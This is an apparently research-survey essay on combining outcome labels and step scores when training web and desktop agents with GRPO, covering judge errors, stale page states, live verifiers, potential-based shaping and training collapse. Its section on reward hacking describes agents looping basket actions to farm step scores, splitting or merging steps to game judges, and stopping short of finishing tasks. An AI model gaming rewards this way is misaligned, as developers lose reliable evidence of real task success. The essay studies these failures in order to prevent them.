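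Another rule tells judges to avoid hindsight and rate each step on the information then available. In the two-opening example, this protects the agent that opened a new monitor and found the wrong returns policy. But the rule conflicts with the paper's observation that the usefulness of a neutral step often becomes clear only later. As a workable compromise, judges could use later pages to establish facts, such as which field the agent typed into, but rate the choice by what the agent had seen when it made it.

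The right label for run B's detours is also unclear. Opening a wrong item rules it out, which reduces uncertainty and could earn +1, but exploration is also the standard example of a 0. The paper's analysis of judging errors separates essential exhaustive search (+1), acceptable exploration (0) and redundant attempts (−1). Because the returns policies appear only on the item pages, B's item visits count as essential search.

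Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.767. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have increased their agreement. A separate group that relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps.

Human annotators labeled between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs as bad (−1), depending on the source of the tasks, so training on success alone would reinforce a fair number of bad steps. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the human step labels but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The two judges examined in detail had the most trouble with neutral steps and most often mistook them for good ones, so such a judge would tend to reward wasted steps.

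### Should training reward a repaired mistake?

The argument for rewarding repairs is that agents will make mistakes anyway and need to know what to do next. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports fine-tuning a Qwen model on 8,577 verified recovery runs from desktop workflows. The share of tasks the model solved from a clean starting state in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows helped much less. In this test, the benefit of learning from repairs outweighed any harm from making the model more prone to mistakes.

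*Lost in Recovery* suggests that ordinary successful runs may not be enough for training, because training on runs that only move forward may weaken recovery. Agents that developers had trained extensively on completing tasks gained less than general-purpose models from explicit requests to restore an earlier state, although the models also differed in other ways.

The main argument against rewarding these runs is that the reward can reinforce the mistake as well as the repair. Under GRPO, an agent that wrongly picks the home address and then corrects it becomes more likely to do both. Scoring steps separately can also encourage mistakes. If a judge takes the mistake for harmless exploration and scores it 0, then scores the repair +1, an agent trained on the sum of its scores gains a point by making a mistake and fixing it. Scoring the mistake −1 removes that gain. Some shaping rewards are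 designed to cancel in the same way when an agent takes a detour and returns.

Repairs are also unreliable. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes a desktop agent with built-in backtracking, which it used in 35.8% of tasks. Backtracking took 2.72 steps on average and reached a valid state in 65.5% of attempts, so an agent that avoids the mistake saves steps and doesn't risk a failed repair.

A developer who trains on recorded runs can keep the mistake and the repair apart by masking the mistake. The model reads the mistaken steps as context but learns only from what follows. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which concerns reasoning problems, uses the loss

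loss = −Σ log P(next token of the repair | problem, mistaken steps, repair so far)

The sum covers only the tokens of the repair, so the training does not directly make the mistaken steps more likely. *ReTerm* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line agents. A stronger model takes over from a failed attempt, and the agent learns only from what the stronger model wrote. The researchers also removed recoveries from the training data if they repeated unsuccessful commands without adjusting them.

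Masking does not discourage the mistake. A penalty might, but *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) reports that one lowered the final performance of an agent that answers questions from a structured database. The agent lost 0.2 for each query that timed out or used a relation it had never seen, up to a total of 0.5. The paper suggests that the penalty discouraged trial and error in runs that could still have succeeded. A bad query does no lasting damage in this setting, so the result isn't evidence against penalizing an order sent to the wrong address.

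For web agents, the safest policy is therefore to remove positive credit from a mistake the agent later repairs, keep the credit for the repair, and penalize only actions that cause harm the agent can't undo. Run B contains no mistakes, so all three visits to wrong item pages should keep their credit.

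## Pages that are out of date and state the judge cannot see

The checks described so far rely mostly on page views, which can be stale or incomplete. A page view is stale if it no longer matches the site's state when the agent acts or the judge rates the action. It is incomplete if it leaves out a fact that matters, such as the address saved with an order. In either case, a step can look right or wrong on screen when the opposite is true on the site.

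### How the page and the site come apart

Some mismatches come from timing. An agent that takes its screenshot too early may conclude that a shop has no 27-inch monitors when the results are still loading. An agent that takes too long to decide may click on something that has moved. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a colour-matching game in which the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it needed to produce the click, which would have landed on an orange one. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes this risk to agents being unable to check a web page and act on it in a single step.

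Other mismatches start on the server. A session can expire while the page still shows the user as logged in, so the next click leads to a login form. After the agent reads the page, the shop can change a price, or the user can change the basket in another tab. A page can also display "Address saved" before the server has accepted the change, and keep the message after the server rejects the change.

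A judge can also mark a successful run as a failure. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an agent updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open spreadsheet window didn't refresh. A model judge that saw only screenshots called the run a failure, although the file held the right values.

An agent can also be wrong about a page that is up to date. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested an agent on copies of real websites. On the job site, it never switched on the "Remote" filter because it believed the filter was already on. The page view from just before the action can distinguish this kind of error from one caused by an out-of-date page. If the view showed the true state, the agent misread it.

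### How often it happens

Su and colleagues measured timing failures on 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld, using the usual fixed pauses between steps. For the two agents they tested, 9.6% and 11.4% of steps had a premature observation, a screenshot taken before the last action had taken full effect. Stale actions, which were valid on the screen the agent saw but not on the screen present when they ran, made up 17.4% and 17.2%. These figures are based on changes on screen, so they leave out server changes that never appeared there.

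The closest figure for websites comes from 49 tasks on pages that change while the agent acts, such as live dashboards and games. When Su and colleagues switched off their system's check before each action, the target element had changed in 15.9% of the actions aimed at a particular element. Ordinary shops and forums change less, so their rate is probably lower. There appear to be no published rates for ordinary live websites, or for expired sessions and changed shopping baskets.

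### An address that was never saved

Suppose that in a version of run C, the shop fills in the home address and the agent selects "office" in the address menu. The menu shows "office" immediately, and the page sends the change to the server in the background. The server rejects it, but the page doesn't report the error. The agent then places the order, which is saved with the home address, and gets a thank-you page that doesn't mention the address.

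| Who judges | What they see | Verdict | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | "Office" in the menu, then the thank-you page | Task done | No |
| Step judge | The same pages | Both actions were good | Right about the choice of address, wrong about its effect |
| Outcome checker that reads the last screenshot | The thank-you page | 1 | No, this is a false success |
| Outcome checker that reads the saved order | The home address | 0 | Yes |

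The step scores and the outcome label conflict only when the checker reads the order. When the checker uses the screenshot, they agree and are both wrong, so no one has a reason to look further.

The step that selected "office" failed in execution, but penalizing it would teach the agent not to choose the office, so it is better to leave that step out of training. Placing the order was a mistake if a review page showed the home address, because the agent should have read it. If no page showed the address, the failure was outside the agent's control.

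### Waiting for the page to settle

*WEBSERV* (2025) explains that a fixed pause after each action either wastes time or misses late updates. Its training environment instead waits until the page has had no unfinished network requests for a set period, such as half a second, and returns an error if that doesn't happen in time. This would help if the agent had placed the order while the request to change the address was still unfinished, but not if the server had already rejected the change, because a rejected request also counts as finished.

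Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, monitors the screen instead of the network. A small model reads the incoming frames and stops the agent's reasoning if a dialog, an error or a new page appears. It also discards an action whose target has gone, and wakes the agent once the screen stops changing. With the larger of the two agents, premature observations on the desktop tasks fell from 9.6% to 2.6% of steps and stale actions from 17.4% to 8.3%. The time spent outside the agent's model calls fell from 197 to 133 seconds per task.

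The success rate changed much less. It rose from 66.3% to 68.0% on the desktop tasks, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On the changing web pages it rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about seven more successes in 147 runs. NightWatch also wouldn't catch the unsaved address, because a still screen with "office" in the menu wouldn't make it wait.

### Comparing the page before and after an action

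*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent for live websites whose software takes a fingerprint of the page before and after each action. The fingerprint includes the page's address, title, number of elements, text length and scroll position. If nothing has changed, the software reports to the agent which element the action hit. After filling in a field, the software reads the value back.

The first version of this comparison covered only the main page, so when a click worked inside an embedded frame, the agent received the note "no detectable change" and gave up on an action that had succeeded. A step judge given the same note would probably have marked the click as failed. Han fixed this by adding the embedded frame to the fingerprint. However, accurate notes were not enough to change the agent's behaviour. On ten tasks where it kept repeating actions without effect, it still solved none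 and used the same 400 steps in total.

Comparing the current page with the version used for planning, just before the action, can catch a target that has moved. *Nexus* (2026) tested tying each planned action to a recorded version of the page, with only two trials per condition. The system rejected both outdated actions when a new snapshot had recorded the page change, but allowed both when the page had changed without a new snapshot.

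Checks of this type can also be too sensitive. Su and colleagues tested an earlier method that compares the pixels around the target before each click. On the changing web pages, the larger agent succeeded in 33.3% of runs with this method and 39.5% without it. They attribute the drop to harmless refreshes, which the method couldn't distinguish from changes that made the click wrong.

The unsaved address passes all these comparisons. The menu changed when the agent used it, and reading its value back gives "office".

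### Tracking an item through the run

Sometimes the pages do contain the contradiction, but many steps apart. In *StainFlow*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) follow each item that matters to the task through the whole run. A model first lists items that a screenshot can confirm, such as the delivery address, with a rule for recognizing each one. It then looks for every item in every screenshot and records its state. Each item also has a "stain", a number from 0 to 1 that is high when the item is on screen and fades when it isn't:

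stain = confidence that the item is on screen, if the model finds it

stain = γ × previous stain, if it doesn't

The factor γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the item. If γ is 0.8 and the model finds the address with confidence 0.9, the confidence carried forward falls to 0.72 and then to about 0.58 over the next two pages that don't show the address.

A step becomes a candidate when an item's stain is high or changes sharply. The model examines that step and its neighbours, along with any other steps where the same item's stain was high or changed sharply. A judge that sees only a fixed window of recent pages could miss those other steps. The candidate counts as a key step only if the evidence establishes a new fact relevant to the task. To decide whether the run succeeded, the model uses the key steps, the final state of each item and the last screenshots.

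If the agent later opens its order history and the page shows "home", this method can compare that page with the one where the menu showed "office". If no page shows the saved address, the method has nothing to compare. The stain reflects how recently the item was on screen, so a high value doesn't mean that "office" is, or ever was, the saved address.

Hao and colleagues report a 1.8% relative gain in judging whether runs succeeded, on a collection from several platforms. That gain would raise an accuracy of 80% to about 81.4%.

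### Inspecting the live site after the run

The remaining option is to open the order and read the address. Several recent verifiers do this with a second agent, which takes over the browser or computer after the first finishes.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that omits the agent's plans. If that isn't enough, it requests earlier screenshots, and only after that inspects the computer itself by running commands or using the interface.

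Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, divide the work between two models. A judge writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. A separate probe then looks for evidence on the unresolved ones, in at most two rounds of 15 actions each. Only the judge receives training, and its reward depends on whether it used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
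|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An undecided verdict gets −1. If p is the chance of a correct verdict without the probe and q the chance with it, and the judge always reaches a verdict, probing has the higher expected reward when

q − 0.3 > 1.7p − 0.7

If the probe would settle the question for certain (q = 1), the judge should use it whenever p is below about 0.82.

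The next table compares verifiers with and without live inspection. Shi and colleagues' verifier also writes conditions first, then checks them in files, settings and the interface.

| Verifier | Runs | Comparison | Accuracy without inspection | Accuracy with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, human labels | 361 desktop | Best judge of recorded runs | 84.7% | 92.9% |
| Cui and colleagues, script labels | 361 desktop | The same judge | 78.1% | 83.1% |
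| Shi and colleagues | 321 desktop | Same model, first and last screenshots | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 414 desktop | Same judge, no probe | 74.1% | 82.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 web | Best judge of recorded runs with the same base model | 57.8% | 62.8% |

The rise from 84.7% to 92.9% is about 30 more correct verdicts. The comparison judge saw only the last 15 screenshots of each run, which could explain part of its lower accuracy. But when Cui and colleagues removed their verifier's tools for inspecting the computer, its accuracy against the script labels fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, almost the level of the comparison judge. Inspection therefore seems to account for most of the gain. The lead is smaller over an earlier verifier that also inspects the computer, which reached 87.3% against the human labels.

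The web result is much weaker. Wang and colleagues trained their judge only on desktop tasks and tested it on a hard set of web tasks, so training it on websites might help. On a desktop, a verifier may also be able to read the saved file directly, while their web probe could only open pages. So far, the evidence that live inspection works well comes mainly from desktop tasks.

Inspection also depends on knowing where to look. In one desktop example, the condition was that the Presenter Console feature should be off. When the judge also named the menu that held the setting, the probe confirmed the condition in two steps. Without the location, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting. For the monitor, "the order's details page shows the office address" is a better condition than "the order goes to the office" because it names the page to check.

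A verifier can also mark a successful run as failed when its search for evidence fails. Shi and colleagues' verifier accepts a condition only with explicit evidence. With GPT-5.5, it rejected 34 of 152 successful runs and accepted 8 of 169 failed ones.

### What inspection costs and what it can't recover

In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 tokens per run to look at two screenshots. Live inspection used a median of about 15,000 tokens and a mean of about 60,000, with the mean raised by a few runs that needed very long searches. Starting with the recorded pages, as Cui and colleagues do, avoids this extra token use when those pages already provide enough evidence.

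The verifier may also change what it inspects. Shi and colleagues ran each task's checking script after the judge had finished. The scripts counted 171 successes after judges that only looked at screenshots, but between 152 and 164 after judges that used tools. They attribute the difference to the tools altering the computer, although variation between replays could also contribute. A scripted checker should therefore record the outcome label before a verifier acts on the site. Wang and colleagues tell their web probe never to create, send or buy anything, but opening a message can still mark it as read.

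Inspection shows the site as it is now, which may not be how the agent left it. If the user notices the home address and changes it to the office address, a later check will find "office" and wrongly pass the run. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce the original state either. Shi et al. and Wang et al. both tested their verifiers only on runs that ended in a stable state when repeated, so their results exclude many of the runs where timing mattered most.

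A record made during the run avoids this problem. Sahu and Pandey's copies of websites keep a timestamped log of every change to the database, which would show whether the address change was saved. On a live shop, only the operator has such a log, but a developer can save the browser's network traffic, including the server's replies. In the address example, the saved traffic would still contain the rejection after the user had corrected the order.

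## Adding step scores to the outcome reward

Checking labels and scores removes some conflicts, but in runs like B and C a correct outcome label can still disagree with the step scores. A developer who trains on both needs a mixed reward, which combines them into one training signal. The simplest mixed rewards add the two together. If the step scores get too much weight, a failed run can get a higher total reward than a successful one.

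### Adding the mean step score to the label

The most direct version gives each run one number:

reward = outcome label + w × mean step score

The developer chooses the weight w. GRPO then uses these rewards in place of the labels. The table shows the result for the four monitor runs.

| Run | Label | Mean step score | Reward, w = 1 | Advantage, w = 1 | Reward, w = 2 | Advantage, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
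| A | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | +1.30 | 2.80 | +1.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 | +0.43 | 1.72 | +0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 1.80 | +0.14 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.43 | 0.40 | −1.50 |

With w = 2, the run that sent the monitor to the wrong address ranks above the run that delivered it correctly. C also has a positive advantage, so training makes all of its steps more likely, including the order to the home address.

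C overtakes B when 0.90w > 1 + 0.36w, which means that w must be larger than 1/0.54, or about 1.85. In general, a failed run outranks a successful one when

w > 1 / (mean step score of the failed run − mean step score of the successful run)

If step scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between two means can't exceed 1, so any w below 1 keeps every successful run above every failed one. The threshold also depends on how the judge scores exploration. If B's detours each scored 0.4 instead of 0, B's mean would be 0.60 and C would overtake it only above w = 3.33.

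A failed run can get a positive advantage even when every successful run has a higher reward, because GRPO compares each run with the group's average. C's advantage turns positive at about w = 1.61, before its reward exceeds B's. When successes are rare, a much smaller weight is enough. Suppose one run in eight succeeds, the average step score across the runs is 0.50, and a failed run has a mean step score of 0.90. That run gets a positive advantage when 0.40w exceeds 1/8, which happens once w is above about 0.31.

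If every run in the group fails, the size of w has no effect. In a group with two runs like C and two like D, the labels are all 0, so only the step scores separate the runs, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. Both C runs get +1 and both D runs get −1, whether w is 2 or 0.01. The agent would learn nothing from this group with outcome-only training. Step scores are added mainly to provide a signal in such cases, but here that signal trains the agent to order to the wrong address.

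The same thing happens in reverse when every run succeeds. In a group of two runs like A and two like B, each B run gets −1 for looking at item pages it had to look at.

### Giving each step its own advantage

A second version keeps the outcome advantage and adds a separate one for each step:

step advantage = outcome advantage + α × (step score − mean of all step scores) / standard deviation of all step scores

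The mean and standard deviation are calculated over every step of every run in the group. The four monitor runs have 23 steps in total, with a mean score of 0.513 and a standard deviation of 0.441. A step that scores 0 is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and one that scores 1 is 1.11 above it.

| Step | Score | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A orders to the office | 1.0 | +1 | +1.55 | +2.11 |
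| B opens a wrong item or goes back | 0 | +1 | +0.42 | −0.16 |
| C searches | 0.8 | −1 | −0.67 | −0.35 |
| C orders to the home address | 1.0 | −1 | −0.45 | +0.11 |
| D opens an unrelated page | 0 | −1 | −1.58 | −2.16 |

At α = 0.5, every step has the same sign as its run's outcome. B's detours turn negative above about α = 0.86, and C's fatal order turns positive above about α = 0.90, so at α = 1 training discourages B's exploration and encourages C's order.

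Even at α = 0.5, the order to the wrong address in C gets a smaller penalty than the search, which is backwards. The problem comes from the judge's scores, not the formula. If the judge had scored the order 0, the order would get −1.53 at α = 0.5 and the search −0.62, so the order would get the larger penalty, as a developer would want. Scoring B's detours at 0.4 would keep their credit positive up to about α = 1.58, but it would not correct the credit within C.

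How safe a given α is depends on how many runs in the group succeed. With GRPO, a successful run has an outcome advantage of √(failures/successes) and a failed run has one of −√(successes/failures). The next table uses α = 0.5 and groups of eight runs, and assumes the two steps' scores are as far above and below the mean as in the example.

| Successful runs out of 8 | C's fatal order | B's detours |
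|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.55 | no successful run |
| 1 | +0.17 | +2.06 |
| 4 | −0.45 | +0.42 |
| 7 | −2.09 | −0.20 |
| 8 | no failed run | −0.58 |

A weight that looks safe when half the runs succeed therefore reinforces fatal errors on hard tasks and penalizes exploration on easy ones. One improvement over the first version is that α still has an effect when every run fails, because it multiplies the step term after the division, so halving α halves the effect.

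### What the published systems gained

SeekJudge uses the first form with a weight of 2, which would be above the threshold in the monitor example, but its scores are on a smaller scale. Wan and colleagues sort each step into one of nine classes, with scores from −0.15 for a harmful action or false claim of success to +0.15 for completing a subgoal. Doubling these scores gives a step term between −0.30 and +0.30. That range of 0.60 corresponds to w = 0.6 for scores that run from 0 to 1.

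SeekJudge also replaces the 1-or-0 label with a continuous run score, so the scores of a successful run and a failed run may differ by much less than 1. Suppose it classed B's six detour steps as off the correct path (−0.05 each), both B's and C's orders as completed subgoals (+0.15 each), and everything else as neutral. The step term would be −0.03 for B and +0.075 for C. C would then outrank B only if their run scores were within about 0.1 of each other, which could happen if the judge had low confidence about both runs.

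Wan and colleagues trained two models on three groups of OSWorld tasks. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task group, agents trained with SeekJudge had a test success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on the scripted labels, with a standard error of 1.15 points. The gain was about 5.1 points for one model and 1.5 for the other. But the whole reward differed between the two sets of agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

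A separate test on presentation-software tasks gives a better idea of the step term's effect. Success was 33.6% with the continuous run score alone and 38.8% with the step term added. This 5.2-point gain could partly be luck, because repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 2.8. With a plain yes-or-no verdict from the same judge and no step scores, success was 35.9%.

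Wan and colleagues call SeekJudge's usual reward the weak form of a process reward, because the step scores affect only the run's total. They also tested a strong form, which adds each step's own score to the run's reward before GRPO standardizes over all steps. The strong form gave no consistent benefit over the weak form. It changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across the six combinations, and by about −1.6 on average. The largest gain and the largest loss both came from the operating-system tasks, of which the test set had only 12.

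Shang and colleagues had better results with the separate step advantage. They used α = 0.5 and groups of eight runs on tasks in Chrome and two office programs. The mean success rate over three runs was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with outcome-only training and 34.5% with their adaptive-group scores. The outcome-only percentages are consistent with a set of 140 tasks, so the gain over outcome-only training would be about six tasks. The largest improvement was in Chrome, from 37.0% to 43.4%.

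When Shang and colleagues put SeekJudge's step scores into the same formula, the success rate reached only 31.4%. The quality of the scores therefore seems to matter more than including them, although the researchers don't report how much the results varied between runs.

Hao and colleagues use the same formula and weight for StainFlow. They trained an agent on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real phone apps, and its success rate rose from 54.3% with outcome-only training to 62.3% with step scores added. When they used a smaller verifier and compared weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, a weight of 0.5 did best, at 60.3%. A weight near 0.5 has now worked in two systems, but both score steps between 0 and 1 and train in groups of eight.

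StainFlow's scores also agreed with the outcome on average, with a mean of 0.81 for steps in successful runs and 0.39 for steps in failed runs. When Hao and colleagues removed the part that links evidence across distant steps and used only the stain values, the average in failed runs rose to 0.62 with the smaller verifier. Success fell to 56.0%, not far above outcome-only training. They note that they haven't tried larger datasets or longer training, so it's unclear whether the gain would last.

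A further test, on question answering instead of web tasks, examined training without the outcome reward. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. For this comparison, they scored steps by matching the model's evidence against the known supporting facts.

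| Training signal | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% |
| Step scores only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and step scores | 61.4% |

Training on step scores alone barely improved the model's answers, even though the scores came from annotated evidence. Adding them to the outcome reward improved results by 3.7 points. Without annotated evidence, step scores from rule-based checks added 2.5 points, and those from a model judge added only 0.6.

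Xu and colleagues mix the signals as

reward = w × outcome + (1 − w) × process score

They train on outcomes alone for the first 50 updates and then draw a new w between 0 and 1 at random for each group. If the monitor runs' mean step scores were used as the process scores, C would outrank B whenever w was below 0.54/1.54, or about 0.35, which would happen in just over a third of draws. Starting with outcomes alone doesn't prevent this. A developer who copied the schedule for web tasks could restrict w to values above 0.5, which rules out any reversal for scores between 0 and 1.

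### Paying for changes in progress

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of adding step rewards that cannot change which behaviour is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state of the task a value Φ, called its potential. For a web agent, Φ could be an estimate of how close the current page and account are to completing the request. The agent gets a payment for each step equal to the change in that estimate:

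payment = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

For a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the payments add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential after the end of a run is always 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). All runs of one task start in the same state, so each gets the same total and their order can't change. (If the training method discounts later rewards by a factor γ, the payment has to be γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), and the discounted total cancels in the same way.)

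Suppose Φ is 0 at the start, 0.25 on the list of monitors, 0.15 on any wrong page, 0.50 on the right monitor's page, and 0.75 once that monitor is in the basket.

| Run | Payments, step by step | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.25, then −0.10 and +0.10 three times, then +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| C | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +0.25, 0, −0.10, 0, −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

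B loses 0.10 each time it opens a wrong item and regains it when it returns to the list. In A and C, the last step-score term is −0.75, and the outcome label is added at the same step. Placing the order therefore receives 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 in A and 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 in C. C is penalized at the step that made it fail, even though the judge never noticed the address, because the outcome label replaces the judge's score for the final page.

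This safety limits how much shaping can help. If a trainer adds up the rewards over each whole run, the advantages are the same as with labels alone, so the estimates have no effect. If it instead credits each step with all the reward from that step on, the step gets the outcome minus Φ(current state). This can reduce noise, but two actions taken from the same page still get equal credit if both runs succeed, so it doesn't distinguish B's detour from A's direct route. Shaping is more useful in methods that learn to predict future reward, because they can learn from the shaping rewards before the run ends.

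If the trainer instead scores each step by its own reward, it does distinguish a detour from a direct step. But it no longer optimizes the run's total reward, so the proof doesn't apply.

The proof also requires the final potential to be 0. If the judge rated the thank-you page 1.0 and the trainer kept that value, C's added rewards would sum to +1, and an agent could get them by reaching a thank-you page for any order. Each state needs a single stored score. If the judge scores the same page view differently on arrival and on departure, the difference stays in the total.

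A poor estimate doesn't change how complete runs rank, but it can slow learning by rewarding steps that lead nowhere and subtracting that reward only later. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover every form of step reward, so in other forms bad model ratings can change which behaviour is best. The paper limits ratings to between 0 and 1 and warns that the guarantee no longer strictly holds if more than about 1% of the model's ratings are malformed or out of range.

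### How GRPO can magnify small payments

Wang (2026) shows in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that step rewards of this kind can ruin training with GRPO even when their total is tiny. The agents worked on WebShop and on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. At each step the agent also predicted features of the next observation, such as its location, and Φ was the accuracy of that prediction. The step reward was λ = 0.1 times the change in accuracy. Over a run, the step rewards could add at most 0.1, while completing an ALFWorld task gave a reward of 10.

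Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so they ended up predicting almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

The cause is the cancellation described earlier for groups in which every run fails. If s is what a run or step earns before multiplication by λ, then

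advantage = (λs − mean of λs) / (standard deviation of λs) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The weight on the step scores, λ, cancels out when the step scores account for most of the variation in reward within the group. Wang tested λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%.

The training software made the problem worse by standardizing over individual steps instead of whole runs. Step rewards that cancel over a run still vary from step to step, and the software divides by their standard deviation. The largest possible advantage is 1.5 when standardizing over four values, but about 14 when standardizing over a group of about 200 steps. The largest advantages Wang measured were between 5 and 9.

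Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of comparable training without the added step scores. Without the division, a small λ again has a small effect. Skipping the groups where every run failed recovered only part of the lost success.

The potential in these tests also breaks the 1999 proof's condition that it not depend on the agent's behaviour, because the agent could raise its own score by making better predictions or choosing predictable places. It would be harder for an agent to raise an independent step judge's scores that way, so a web agent might not collapse like this. But the cancellation is arithmetic and applies to any step score added to the reward before the division. The cancellation may also help to explain why the separate step advantage worked for Shang and for Hao and their colleagues, since α keeps its effect there.

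### How agents exploit step scores

Training can also teach an agent to collect step scores without completing the task, which developers call reward hacking. Suppose an agent repeatedly adds the right monitor to the basket and removes it, until the agent reaches a limit of 50 steps. The judge gives 0.8 each time the monitor goes in and 0 each time it comes out. Another agent opens the right item and stops. The table compares both with run A, using a weight of 1.

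| Reward | Run A | Repeats the basket step | Stops at the right item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label + sum of step scores | 4.60 | 21.00 | 1.80 |
| Label + mean step score | 1.90 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Label + changes in potential | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives an agent that never finishes more than four times the reward of one that succeeds. Averaging them removes that incentive, which is why Wan and colleagues do it. But the agent that stops early then gets the same 0.90 as run C, so an agent that often fails at the final step may learn to avoid taking it. If the agent is rewarded for changes in potential instead, it loses 0.25 each time it removes the monitor and gains nothing from the loop.

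*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) reports on an agent that avoided finishing its task, which was to find situations in which a mobile robot would collide with something. The agent earned a reward at each moment based on the risk of a collision, and it learned to keep the robot in medium-risk situations instead of causing one. Ending such episodes early reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Rewarding only the highest risk in each episode eliminated it in the test runs.

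Language models do something similar on reasoning problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up step scores made a model produce more steps of general thinking and fewer that worked towards a solution. With an unsuitable baseline for the step scores, the model instead learned to put everything into one very long step. In a run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed at training step 365, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

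Averaging the step scores can also fail. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the mean step score made up 40% of one reward, and models split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share that the judge marked correct. Another reward divided each run's credit by its number of steps, and models merged the whole solution into a single step to avoid the division. A web agent has less freedom to do either, because the browser fixes what counts as one command. It could still offset a bad action by adding easy ones that the judge rates highly. If the judge scored C's final order 0, for example, 16 extra steps scored 0.8 each would raise C's mean from 0.65 to 0.77.

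Xu and colleagues limit this by capping the total from all the checks in a run at 1, however many steps the agent takes. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains agents that use a command line, adds simple rules that can only subtract from the reward, so the agent can't earn anything by satisfying them. They penalize the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, commands that only print fixed text, and taking no action on any step but the last. A web version could penalize a third identical click that leaves the page unchanged, though it would need an exception for pages that are still loading.

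### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning is a step score that rises while success stays flat or falls. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned step rewards for writing critiques that matched human ones. Late in training, it learned to repeat the same critique, which made its responses very long and raised its step reward while its outcome reward fell. The developers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

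To see this pattern, a developer needs a measure of success that the agent isn't training on. Wan and colleagues compared pass rates on the same training runs according to each judge and according to OSWorld's scripts. The table shows how much each rate changed over 75 training steps.

| Judge used as the reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the scripts | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
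| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

The scripts did not confirm most of the improvement that CUAJudge reported. Scripts that reject valid work may account for some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why it grew by 25 points during training. A small gap doesn't prove that training was useful. OS-Themis had the smallest gap, yet the agents trained on it did worse on the test tasks at the end of training than after 15 steps. These judges rated whole runs, but the same comparison works for mean step scores.

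A developer who trains on a mixed reward should track the following at every checkpoint:

1. The mean step score and the success rate, with success measured by a separate outcome checker on tasks the agent doesn't train on.
2. The number of steps per run, separately for successes and failures, along with repeated actions and runs that reach the step limit. A sudden fall in length matters as much as a rise, since the agent may be stopping early. Shorter runs are a good sign only if success also rises, as with StainFlow, where the average fell from 21.0 steps with outcome-only training to 18.4.
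3. The share of groups in which every run fails or every run succeeds, because step scores alone decide the advantages there.
4. How often the final committing action of a failed run gets a positive advantage. This counts errors like C's directly, and the trainer already has the numbers.
5. The share of step ratings that are missing, malformed or out of range.

It's important to act on these signs early, because none of the attempted fixes worked once Wang's agents had fully collapsed on ALFWorld. A warning rule based on how much the step signal varied within groups predicted three further collapses 13 to 73 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Saving the model regularly lets a developer return to a version from before step scores and success diverged.

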